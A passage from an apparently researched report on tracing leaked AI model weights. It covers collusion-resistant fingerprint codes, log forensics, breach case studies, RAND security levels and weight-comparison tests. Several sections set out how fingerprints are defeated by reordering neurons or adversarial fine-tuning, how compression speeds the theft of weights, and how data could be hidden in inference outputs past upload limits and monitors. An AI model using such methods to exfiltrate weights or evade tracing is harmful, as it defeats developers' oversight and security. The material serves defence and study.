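| 1 | 111 111 111 |
| 2 | 000 111 111 |
| 3 | 000 000 111 |
| 4 | 000 000 000 |

The investigator finds the first block with a majority of 1s and accuses the recipient with the same number as that block. If recipients 2 and 3 collude, their copies differ only in the middle block. Whatever they write there, the first block stays 000 and the last stays 111, so the investigator accuses one of them.

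Recipients 1 and 3 differ in two blocks, and could frame recipient 2 by writing 000 in the first and 111 in the second. To prevent this, the distributor secretly shuffles the nine positions. The two colluders then see six differences but don't know which block each belongs to. If the blocks are much longer than three bits, any mixture will put about the same share of 1s in both, unlike recipient 2's code.

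Protecting against collusion makes the code much longer. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) gives the history. The length of Boneh and Shaw's codes grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, so doubling the group makes the code 16 times as long. In 2003 Gábor Tardos reduced this to the square, so doubling the group only quadruples the length, and proved that no code can grow more slowly.

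Tardos's code gives each position a secret probability *p*, and each recipient receives a 1 there with that probability. Wherever the leaked copy has a 1, a recipient who also has a 1 gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and one who has a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 0.1, sharing the rare 1 adds three points and lacking it subtracts a third of a point. An innocent recipient's score averages zero, because the colluders never saw that person's code and couldn't imitate it. The colluders' scores rise, because every 1 in the leaked copy must have come from at least one of them.

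The length also depends on how much risk of a false accusation the developer accepts. With 10,000 recipients, a one-in-a-million risk for each innocent person keeps the risk of accusing anyone innocent to about 1 per cent. For that risk, Tardos's formula, 100*c*²⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉, gives 1,400*c*² bits, where *c* is the number of colluders and *ε* is the risk for each innocent person. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, calculated that about a fifth of that would normally be enough. Later theoretical work brought the length down towards 2*c*² ln *n* for *n* recipients, but that result is for large groups and doesn't include the one-in-a-million requirement.

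| Colluders | Tardos's original formula | Škorić and colleagues' estimate | Later theoretical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 bits | 27,000 bits | 1,800 bits |
| 20 | 560,000 bits | 109,000 bits | 7,400 bits |

The smallest of these figures is still about 130 times the 14 bits Alder would need if nobody colluded. If each bit took one secret prompt, the 27,000-bit code would need slightly more prompts than the 24,576 that Nasery and colleagues fitted into their model.

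Liu and colleagues use far shorter Tardos-style codes. With 10,000 recipients, their 32-bit code correctly identified every member of groups of up to five in every trial, and a 48-bit version worked for groups of up to 20. Such short codes work partly because an average of several models reveals more than a string of bits. If two of five colluders have the same symbol, the averaged weights contain 0.4 of that symbol's adapter. But they tested only colluders who average their copies, while Tardos's proof covers anything colluders might do at the positions where their codes differ. The paper's claim to trace groups of up to 100 comes from a test with 100 recipients in total, all of them colluders, so the test could not measure how often the method accuses innocent recipients.

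Guarantees against false accusation are rare in this field. *DeepMarks* (2018) embedded anti-collusion codes in the weights of image classifiers. But according to *ZK-Trace* (2026), this method assumes the investigator reads the code perfectly and sets no limit on false accusations for colluding groups of any size.

Nasery and colleagues give each copy a random selection of secret prompts from a common pool. In their experiment with 2,048 copies, each prompt had a 24.3 per cent chance of going into any given copy. With a pool of 2,048 prompts, a copy contains about 498. Three colluders who run their copies side by side can spot most of these because the answers differ. But about 29 prompts will be in all three copies, and the colluders have no reason to suspect these because the answers match. An innocent recipient's copy will contain only about seven of those 29. With larger pools, the researchers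 almost always identified at least one of the three colluders.

Larger groups of colluders are much harder to catch. The number of prompts that guarantees success grows with 2^*K* × *K*^(*K*+1), where *K* is the number of colluders. This factor is 648 for three colluders and 500,000 for five. Nasery and colleagues think large groups are unlikely because running five models for every question costs five times as much. That applies to colluders who compare their models' answers, but colluders who average their models' weights get a single model that costs no more to run than the original.

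### How well marks survive

Most leaked models are modified before anyone tests them, usually by further training, compression or merging (averaging the weights of two related models).

Nasery and colleagues put 1,024 secret prompts into Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions, after which 77 per cent of the prompts still worked. In a version marked with less care for the model's general performance, 97 per cent still worked, but the average test score was 58.0 instead of 61.1. A developer can therefore make the marks more durable by accepting a somewhat less capable model. With 8,192 prompts, more than 60 per cent still worked.

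Merging a marked model with another model weakens the mark. When the marked model made up 90 per cent of a simple average with its instruction-tuned counterpart, 95 per cent of the prompts still produced the expected answers. That fell to 61 per cent when the marked model made up half of the average, and to only about one in ten when it made up 20 per cent. Even this may be enough to identify the source if unmarked models almost never give the same answers.

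Codes in the weights survived compression well. Liu and colleagues could still read their codes from weights stored at three bits each, although that much compression had already made some of the models unusable. Reading through an API was less reliable, with at least 84 per cent of symbols correct at four bits. After fine-tuning, they read at least 98 per cent of symbols from the router's choices, but the fine-tuning was light, with 300 steps of two examples each. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks survived quantisation, and that in most of its models they also survived fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations almost perfectly.

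Unlike these changes, the attacks in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) were determined attempts to escape detection. The assumed attacker is a dishonest company that has a marked model's weights and offers the model through an API. It knows how the marking scheme works but not the secrets behind it. Of ten published schemes, most of them based on inserted prompts, eight failed completely, and the model remained nearly as useful to ordinary customers. In the other two, 94 and 65 per cent of the test queries failed. The scheme that could hold 24,576 prompts, which Nasery had helped to design, was among the eight.

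A suspect model may still carry the mark in its weights even if it gives none of the expected answers through an API, because the company running the API controls what the investigator sees. Liu and colleagues expect owners to rely mainly on the weights, obtained by court order if necessary, and to use API tests for preliminary checks. Their code held up in tests against an opponent who understood the method, but they chose those tests themselves, and several of the schemes that failed had also passed their designers' tests.

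## Finding out that a model was taken, and by what route

Alder can use a mark in a leaked file to identify whose copy it was, but only after noticing the leak. A developer may learn of a loss from an alarm on its own network, a supplier's report of a break-in, or a stranger who finds the file online. The investigator usually starts by saving the logs and listing where the developer kept the weights and which people and programs could read them. The investigator then searches for reads that match outgoing traffic, which also narrows down when the weights were taken.

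### Saving the logs

Computers delete old logs automatically, so saving them is urgent. Suppose that on 20 April somebody finds a file on a public website with the hash 7c1e, the same hash as the checkpoint that Alder's training program saved on 3 March. If Alder keeps its storage logs for 30 days, it has already lost the entries up to 20 March, and it will lose another day's entries every day until someone turns off the deletion.

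Keeping logs for thirty days may be far too short. RAND notes that most intrusions by skilled and persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. A developer that discovers one may have logs for only the last few weeks of the intrusion.

The investigator copies the logs to a system the intruder can't reach, records a hash of each copy, and notes who handled it. Wiping and rebuilding an infected machine straight away destroys whatever the intruder left on it, and even a restart clears the memory. Logs can also contain passwords and access keys, so sending them to an outside service for analysis is risky. After its July break-in, Hugging Face ran the forensic analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines, so that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company.

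### Where the copies were and who could read them

The custody record lists the copies Alder meant to make. There are usually others, such as a backup, a disk snapshot, or a folder where an engineer put the model for a test and forgot about it. The investigator can search for files with a known hash or, if someone has altered the copy, for files of about the right size. The list of copies should also include the machines that serve customers, since they hold the weights in memory while they run.

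A model can also be taken from an outside host. In 2024, researchers from the security company Wiz described how they had broken into three services that host AI models: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They uploaded malicious models and escaped from the containers meant to keep customers apart. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that, according to one of the researchers, they had reached millions of confidential items, including models, datasets and code. The three companies fixed the faults. A developer whose model sat on one of these services might have found no trace of the break-in in its own logs, and would have had to ask for the host's logs.

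For each location, the investigator then lists every person and automated program that had permission to read the weights. The list has to show permissions at the time of the loss, because people change jobs and administrators change settings.

Someone without permission may have gained access to the model. RAND's report on model weights lists 38 ways to do this, in nine groups. Four of the groups are ordinary computer break-ins: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the system that checks credentials, and bypassing that system, for example through a less protected copy of the model. The other five are attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical entry; attacks through suppliers; and attacks through people, such as bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

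RAND based this work partly on interviews with 32 experts. They largely agreed about the computer break-ins and disagreed much more about spying, physical entry and suppliers, though they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Insiders are also hard to investigate, because a bribed employee with permission to read the weights produces the same log entry as an honest one.

### Matching reads to outgoing traffic

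Suppose Alder's checkpoint takes up 64 gigabytes. The storage log records that an engineer's account read the whole file onto a research machine called R12 at 02:04 on 2 April. The network log records that between 02:10 and 02:19, R12 sent 66 gigabytes to a storage account Alder doesn't own. The addressing information on each packet would add about 2 gigabytes to the file, and a line that carries one gigabit per second would take about nine minutes to send the total.

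Neither entry is suspicious by itself, since engineers read checkpoints all the time and machines send out large backups. Together they are a strong lead, but they don't prove that the checkpoint left the building. The traffic was probably encrypted, so the network log shows its size and destination but not its contents. The investigator would check whether R12 sends a similar amount every night and ask the storage company who owns the receiving account. The destination can matter more than the amount, as in the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account.

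The storage log also identifies an account, but someone other than its owner may have been using it. Other logs can help settle whether that happened, though each leaves some activity unrecorded.

| Log | What it can show | What a missing entry may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Which account read which file, and when | The log was off, or the copy came from a backup or a running machine's memory |
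| Login | Which account signed in, and from what address | The intruder took over an open session or used a program's key |
| Encryption keys | Which account asked for the key to the weights | The copy was unencrypted, or the machine already had the key |
| Machine activity | Which program opened the file, and whether someone attached a drive | The intruder disabled or edited the log |
| Network | Which machine sent how much, where and when | The copy left on a drive, or through a connection nobody was recording |
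| Cloud administration | Who copied a disk, started a machine or changed permissions | Someone acted inside the host's own systems |
| Model usage | Which account queried the model, and how often | The person was running a separate copy |

Before drawing conclusions from a missing entry, the investigator has to find out whether the log was running. Amazon's cloud service, for example, doesn't log reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns this on. A running log should contain its routine entries. If a storage log normally gains hundreds of entries an hour but has none between 02:00 and 03:00, that suggests somebody interfered with it. If the routine entries continue through the night and none concerns the checkpoint, the investigator can be fairly confident that nobody read it from that store in those hours.

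Investigators can work out when a model was taken partly from the file itself. Checkpoint 7c1e must have been taken between 3 March, when it was created, and 20 April, when it appeared online. If someone has altered the file, the earliest possible date is that of the checkpoint it most resembles. Logs kept in different time zones, or on machines whose clocks have drifted, can make the transfer appear to come before the read, so investigators convert all times to one clock before drawing conclusions.

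### What size gives away

Weights are unusually bulky for a secret. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a line that carries a billion bits per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If a thief first compressed the file sixteenfold, sending the resulting 125 gigabytes would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

An alarm that goes off when a machine sends more than a terabyte in a day would catch the full-sized copy but miss the smaller one. Alder could lower the threshold to 100 gigabytes, but then many ordinary backups and dataset transfers would also set off the alarm.

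Sixteenfold is roughly the compression that Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, reported for a small model of 1.5 billion weights. Companies normally shrink models two- to fourfold, because they need to run the result efficiently straight away. A thief can compress much harder and repair the damage later with some further training. After that repair, the small model scored 54.9 per cent on a standard knowledge test, against 56.5 per cent for the original. (The size they give, 1.15 bits per weight, is closer to a fourteenfold reduction from the usual 16 bits.)

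They estimated that compression could cut the time needed to smuggle out a large model from months to days. This estimate is less certain than the result for the small model. When they shrank a model with seven billion weights about tenfold, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, although they gave it much less repair training. They suggest that compression of 100-fold or more may be possible for larger models, based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but they did not run full tests on those models.

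A developer that relies on volume alarms should assume that the stolen copy will be much smaller than the original, and should add up traffic over weeks and across machines, since a thief can send the file in pieces. Brown and colleagues' model of detection assumes a fixed 0.1 per cent chance each day that the defender notices. At that rate, a theft lasting 300 days has about a 26 per cent chance of discovery, while one that compression shortens to 19 days has about 2 per cent. The real daily chance probably varies, because a thief who sends more data at once is easier to spot, and compressing a large model takes computing work that may show up in the machine's logs.

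The large size of the weights is more useful to the developer if there is a hard limit on outgoing traffic. Ryan Greenblatt made this argument in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, and according to Roy Rinberg, a researcher at Harvard, Anthropic has since adopted such limits. If a company's customers need 200 gigabytes of answers a day and the servers cannot send more than that, a 2-terabyte model would take at least ten days to leave, even if the thief used the whole daily allowance. The 125-gigabyte version would take at least 15 hours.

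Within the limit, a thief who controls the server could still hide pieces of the weights in the answers it sends to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking those answers on a separate, trusted machine. A model picks each word partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known seed, so the trusted machine can repeat the calculation and compare the words. Small differences in arithmetic still let the thief hide a little data. By the paper's estimate, the check would lengthen a theft from days to months or years, by which time the model might be out of date. Without such a check, a very fast leak spread over thousands of servers could finish before anyone responded, leaving the investigator with only the logs.

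These defences don't cover an employee who copies the model to a memory stick, or a copy taken from a supplier. A mark specific to each server would help in more of these cases. Brown and colleagues wrote a code for the time and the server's location into one layer of a model. Writing it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after light fine-tuning. An investigator who found such a copy could read the machine and the date from the code. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the code.

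### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. It discovered one on 6 October, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Someone had used the company's internal credentials to get into a limited number of customer accounts and read the settings of evaluation jobs, which contained secrets such as access keys. At first, Fireworks said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' models, datasets or training data, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

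On 23 October, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider, unnamed in press reports, that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they reached those machines through the provider and ran their own program on them. Fireworks detected this the same day and said that, as of 25 October, it had seen no further successful intrusion into the platform its customers use. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Claims Journal published Bloomberg's report as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

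Fireworks published a fuller account on 9 November, after hiring investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks. It said the intruder who used its credentials had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". The intruders who came through the cloud provider had reached internal data, invoices, payment histories and datasets.

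It is less clear whether the losses included weights. The business site Inc. Russia, citing Fireworks, lists model weights among the compromised data. TechRadar and Bloomberg quote "incomplete models", which could mean models that had not finished training or models for which the intruder got only some of the files. Either would normally contain weights, so the accounts may not conflict, but none of the three reports shows that anyone obtained a complete, working model.

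A customer whose model was among them would need its own records to prove it. Fireworks mainly offers open models, so a customer's model there is often a fine-tuned version of one that anybody can download. If a similar model appeared elsewhere, the customer would have to show that the similar model was closer to the customer's saved checkpoints than to other versions of the same open model.

Customers learned of the breaches in stages:

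- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, warned its own customers on 30 October, Inc. Russia reported. The intruder had obtained an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks, then used other exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. Cursor blocked the last activity it detected on 1 November.
- Notion, which makes workplace software, heard from Fireworks on 2 November, nine days after Fireworks had detected the intruders on its development machines. Fireworks told it on 6 November that they might have reached customer data. By then Notion had cut its connection and deleted its data from Fireworks' systems. The intruders took transcripts of AI chats, affecting about 1 per cent of Notion's users, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*.
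- Uber's drivers heard from Uber. It wrote to those whose personal details the intruders had taken and filed notices with state attorneys general. Inc. Russia put the number of drivers at nearly 150,000.

The first notice from Fireworks was probably accurate when it appeared, but a customer that relied on it would have had no reason to check whether its models were missing until 9 November, about a month after the discovery. By then, a customer that kept its own logs for only 30 days would have lost the entries from the days before 6 October.

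### Access without a copy

A contractor's employee reportedly shared Anthropic's Mythos Preview with colleagues in April 2026. This case requires a different search, because the weights may never have moved. Brown and colleagues assume that an ordinary user receives about ten pages of text a day, or some 30 kilobytes. That is too little to set off an alarm based on network volume. The investigator has to check the usage records instead, to see which accounts sent questions, from which addresses and at what hours. One account in use in two cities at once suggests that its owner has shared it. If the contractor gave all its staff a single account, Anthropic's records might not distinguish between them, and the contractor's own login records would be better evidence.

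Knowledge Space's *claude mythos leak and ai supply chain security*, an unverified summary, gives a different route, in which outsiders used stolen contractor credentials and a web address they could work out from a naming pattern. Responsibility depends on which route was used. If an employee shared access, investigators would examine that employee's conduct and the contractor's rules. If somebody stole the credentials, the employee may be a victim, and the login log should show a login from an unfamiliar address.

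Stolen access on a commercial scale is easier to detect because the account holder is billed for it. Criminals hijack companies' accounts with AI providers and resell the access, which is known as LLMjacking. Greig reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Fireworks believes its intruders wanted this kind of access, which would explain why they targeted keys.

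### RAND's security levels

How much an investigator can reconstruct depends on what the developer was recording beforehand. RAND sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it. The measures that matter most for tracing at the first four are these:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that help an investigator |
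|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | An access log for sensitive files |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Logs of all sensitive interactions, and monitoring of copies across the network |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, automatic detection of unusual activity, and decoys |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that protects the logs and limits outgoing data |

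Decoys are especially useful for discovering a theft. If Alder stores a fake checkpoint that nobody has any reason to open, a single read is worth investigating, however little data leaves the network. At level 4, hardware protects the logs against an intruder who has taken control of a machine and would otherwise edit them.

Level 2 offers weak protection for a company worried about its own staff. RAND doesn't include insiders among the threats that level is meant to stop, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The logs might still identify an engineer who copied the weights, but only after the theft. Level 3 also calls for suppliers to be as secure as the developer, which the Fireworks breaches suggest is difficult when a supplier has its own suppliers.

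Level 5 covers top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposed a first version of more detailed requirements for this level.

RAND extended the framework to know-how in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing it and five corresponding levels of protection. Their main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. That would also help an investigator by leaving fewer people to question.

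## Comparing the weights of two models

An investigator who has the weights of both the source model and the suspected copy can compare them even if neither model was watermarked. Each training run produces different weights, and a copy keeps many of the original's patterns (its fingerprints) even after later changes. If a model is closed, the investigator first needs the owner's consent or a court order to get its weights.

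### Lining up matching layers

The simplest method writes out the matching weights of the two models as long lists and measures how closely the lists agree. For lists *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *a*. Identical lists score 1, and long unrelated lists usually score close to 0.

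*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on descendants of Meta's Llama-2-7B. Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, scored 0.999. CodeLlama, which was trained on a further 500 billion tokens, scored 0.53, still well above the average of 0.03 for unrelated models. But versions that had lost more than half their weights to pruning scored between 0.02 and 0.03, no higher than unrelated models.

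Published scores for this method can differ widely. For WizardMath, another descendant of Llama 2, Tang and colleagues report 0.9996, while *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) repeats a figure of 0.025 from earlier work. The likely reason is a difference in how the weights were lined up. If one model has a few extra vocabulary entries and the program puts all the weights in a single list, every weight after those entries is out of place. Tang and colleagues matched up the corresponding weights first. An expert who reports a low score should therefore explain how they lined up the two files.

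A thief can also deliberately reorder the weights so that they no longer line up with the original's. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results, and passes the total on through its outgoing weights. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's answers. Suppose one neuron has an incoming weight of 0.9 and an outgoing weight of 0.2, and another has −0.3 and 0.7. With the incoming weights first, the list is (0.9, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7). After the swap it is (−0.3, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2), and the similarity between the two lists is −0.18. When Tang and colleagues reordered Llama-3.1-8B throughout, without any training, its similarity to the original fell to 0.04.

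A thief can also alter the weights in attention, the part of the model that decides how much each token should draw on the others, without changing the model's answers. Attention scores depend on the query matrix *Q* and the key matrix *K* only through the product *QK*ᵀ (the ᵀ means that *K*'s rows and columns are swapped). The thief can therefore multiply *Q* by any invertible matrix *C* and cancel the effect in *K*, much as 6 × 2 and 3 × 4 both make 12. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on OPT-1.3B, an older model. The thief has less freedom with Llama and Qwen models, which encode word order by rotating the queries and keys, because only some choices of *C* leave their answers unchanged.

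### Measures that survive rearrangement

Reordering a list doesn't change how spread out its numbers are. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, built a fingerprint on this fact and used it to accuse Huawei of copying a model. They calculate the standard deviation σ of all the numbers in an attention matrix, once for each layer *l*, and rescale the results:

*s*ₗ = (σₗ − mean of σ) / (standard deviation of σ)

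This gives a curve showing how the spread changes from layer to layer. Each model has four such curves, one each for the query, key, value and output matrices. The method calculates the correlation between the matching curves of two models. If one model has more layers, the method stretches the shorter curve to fit.

The measure is quick to calculate and unaffected by reordering. Yoon and colleagues also call it robust to linear projection, which overstates its robustness. In every second layer, a thief could double every number in *Q* and halve every number in *K*. The model would give the same answers, but both curves would zigzag.

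SELF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, withstands both tricks. It starts with two products of the query and key matrices:

*X* = *QK*ᵀ and *Y* = *Q*ᵀ*K*

If a thief reorders the weights with a permutation matrix *P* and transforms them with *C*, *X* becomes *PXP*ᵀ and *Y* becomes *C*ᵀ*Y*(*C*ᵀ)⁻¹. The change to *X* does not alter its singular values, which describe how far a matrix stretches space along each of its main directions. The change to *Y* does not alter its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which a matrix scales the vectors whose direction it preserves.

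For example, if *Q* has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and *K* has 2 and 1, with zeros elsewhere, then *X* has 6 and 1 on its diagonal, and these are its singular values. Doubling *Q* and halving *K* leaves *X* unchanged, and reordering can only swap the 6 and the 1.

Zhang and colleagues take the 256 largest singular values and 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers, rescale them, and add up the differences between the two models. A total below 24 counts as a match. They tested descendants of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B against ten unrelated models. Quantised copies were less than 0.02 from the original. The most distant fine-tuned model, a Qwen model with heavy further training on code, scored 21.0, and the closest unrelated model scored 34.5. One pruned version of Llama 2 scored 23.3, so a slightly stricter threshold would have missed it.

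On LeafBench, a public collection of 65 models from seven families, SELF classified 99.6 per cent of pairs correctly. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it found 97.9 per cent of the related ones. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of 24 partly because it scored best on this collection, so the 99.6 per cent probably slightly overstates SELF's accuracy, though any threshold from 22 to 26 scored above 99 per cent. SELF failed mainly on a model that contained only a small share of another's weights.

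Llama-2-7B was also fine-tuned specifically to move it away from its own fingerprint. Its distance from that fingerprint stayed below 17 even after the training had badly damaged the model.

SELF also matched three distilled models from DeepSeek to the Qwen and Llama models whose weights DeepSeek had started from, all at distances below 5. This doesn't show that SELF can detect distillation, because each distilled model was built from the weights of the model it matched.

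### Tests that give a probability

Zhu and colleagues calculate how often two independent models would, by chance, look as similar as the two being compared. This probability means more to a judge than a distance of 21. To calculate it, they reorder neurons in the same way a thief could.

The investigator makes *T* copies of the source model, each with its neurons in a new random order, and measures how similar each copy is to the suspect. If *k* of the copies are at least as similar to the suspect as the original is, the result is

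*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *T*)

If none of 999 shuffled copies of the source is as similar to the suspect as the original is, *p* is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If the suspect is independent of the source, the original neuron order is no more likely to match best than any of the random ones, so it would come first in only about one in 1,000 tests. If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy, its neurons are still in the original order, and shuffling the source destroys the match.

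To reach one in a million this way, the investigator would need 999,999 shuffled copies. Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut. They match each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other, using each neuron only once, and check whether the matches come out in order:

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of neurons and *d* is the gap between a neuron's position and the position of its match. If five neurons match 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the squared gaps add up to 2 and *r* is 0.9. Unrelated models would produce a random order, and the distribution of *r* for random orders is known, so the investigator can calculate *p* directly. Five neurons would match in perfect order by chance once in 120 tries. A layer with thousands of neurons can give an extremely small *p*.

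Zhu and colleagues got very small p-values for every related pair they tested. One of the models, Llemma, was further trained on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on.

The calculation assumes that the source's training treated all neurons alike, as standard methods do. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is an exception, but it has largely gone out of use for language models. The calculation assumes nothing about the suspect model, so the investigator doesn't have to trust whoever made it. But a thief who reorders the neurons after copying the model will get an unremarkable *p*, so a high *p* doesn't show that the suspect model wasn't copied.

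Zhu and colleagues have a second test for that situation. It pairs up neurons by how they respond to the same inputs, then compares the models. It works on models with different architectures and can find which parts they share. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had cut down to make Llama 3.2-3B. The test still detected a relationship after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch.

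This second test no longer gives an exact probability. Across the 141 unrelated pairs, its values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as exact probabilities would be. However, 141 pairs drawn from 21 models are far too few to check whether a value of 0.001 occurs once in 1,000 times.

### Traces of the random starting values

If a thief takes one of Alder's early checkpoints and trains it for months on different data, little of what Alder's own training produced may survive. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the random values that a model's weights held before training began.

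Researchers found that, given random input, an untrained model is already more likely to output some tokens than others, and that the seed used to generate its starting values determines which ones. Training nearly erases this bias. In their first experiment, the correlation between a trained model and the same model before training was only about 0.006, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But it stayed above zero, and they could measure it reliably with thousands of inputs.

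Their test runs as follows:

1. Feed the same random inputs to both models.
2. In each model, find the outputs with the lowest average scores, and keep those that appear on both lists.
3. For each of these, check whether the inputs that raise or lower it in one model do the same in the other.
4. Compare the resulting correlations with those between two sets of random noise, and report a match if *p* is below 0.01.

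Tong and colleagues trained small models from four different seeds on about 10 billion tokens each. The test linked each trained model only to its own starting values, even though all four were trained on the same text in the same order. It also identified a model after further training on either children's stories or computer code, while the four older methods they tried all failed to identify the one trained on code.

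On 58 published models from LeafBench, a derived model scored higher than an unrelated one about 99 per cent of the time. Among descendants of Llama 2, the evidence weakened with more training. The *p*-value was about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for WizardMath, which was trained on a further 1.8 billion tokens, and 0.002 for CodeLlama, which was trained on a further 500 billion. At a threshold of 0.01, one in 100 unrelated pairs is also expected to match.

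Another weakness is that the test uses random noise as its baseline. Two unrelated models might share patterns that noise lacks, so the test could wrongly indicate a common origin. An investigator could reduce this risk by running the test on control models too.

The test is most useful to a developer that kept its model's untrained weights, ideally with an outside timestamp. The developer can then show that a suspect model descends from the same random numbers, which nobody else would have produced by chance.

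### Following the calculation through the layers

Other methods compare the hidden states of two models as they process the same text. A hidden state is a list of numbers, computed at each layer, that represents the text so far. If the two models produce similar hidden states, one might be derived from the other.

Tang and colleagues found two faults with this reasoning. First, the usual similarity score is inflated when the hidden states are long and the texts few. Two sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, scored 0.976 out of 1. A known correction reduced this to 0.001. Second, even with the correction, seven unrelated models averaged 0.69. The same models with random weights averaged 0.46, which suggests that training on similar text makes models resemble one another.

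Tang and colleagues therefore proposed comparing how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. If *h*ₗ is the hidden state on entering layer *l*, they calculate three numbers for each text and layer:

- ρₗ = |*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ| / |*h*ₗ|, the size of the layer's change relative to what it received
- δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁, the difference from the previous layer's relative change
- *e*ₗ = |*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*₀|, the total distance from the starting point

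If a layer changes (3, 4) into (3, 5), the change has length 1, the original has length 5, and ρ is 0.2. Reordering the neurons might turn these into (4, 3) and (5, 3), but the lengths stay the same. Tang and colleagues subtract each layer's average so the fingerprint reflects how the model treats one text differently from another. They take the cosine similarity between the two models, averaged over 200 texts and all layers. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a match.

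The evaluation covered 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. The method classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly. If the unrelated pairs were independent, this result would still be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. They come from only seven families, so they are not independent and the true rate is less certain.

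At the same threshold, AttnDiff wrongly matched 71 per cent of the unrelated pairs, and an older method called REEF matched all of them. That comparison is a little unfair to AttnDiff because a higher threshold would have suited it better. Its related pairs scored 0.99 on average and its unrelated pairs 0.75.

The methods respond differently to the same alterations, as results for some descendants of Llama-2-7B show. The SELF distances are from Zhang and colleagues, and the other figures are from Tang and colleagues.

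| Descendant | Alteration | Cosine similarity of weights | SELF distance (match if below 24) | Trajectory similarity (match if 0.5 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 370 million tokens of training | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion tokens | 0.93 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion tokens | 0.53 | 12.7 | 1.00 |
| Llemma | 700 billion tokens | 0.51 | 12.7 | 1.00 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B | Pruning only | 0.02 | 23.3 | 0.88 |

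The trajectory method depends on keeping the test texts secret. Tang and colleagues simulated a thief who knows the method and fine-tunes the model to evade detection. The similarity fell close to −1, the lowest possible score, on the thief's own texts, but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret texts. Stronger attacks mostly just damaged the model.

But secrecy also lets a dishonest accuser choose texts that suit the accusation. Zhang and colleagues showed that this can work with HuRef, an older method whose fingerprint also depends on the input. They searched for input that would make two unrelated models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, look alike, and raised the similarity from 28 to 95 per cent without changing either model. A court would have reason to be wary of the trajectory method even if nobody has tried this on it. A neutral expert could choose the texts, or the owner could publish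 a hash of them before the suspect model appears.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron models as a check

NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, some on weights from Meta's Llama and some on its own weights. It documents the origin of each model, so researchers can check whether a fingerprint agrees with the documentation. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Models don't have passports*, using a tool from the network company Cisco that compares weights and a tool from the firm VAIL that compares behaviour.

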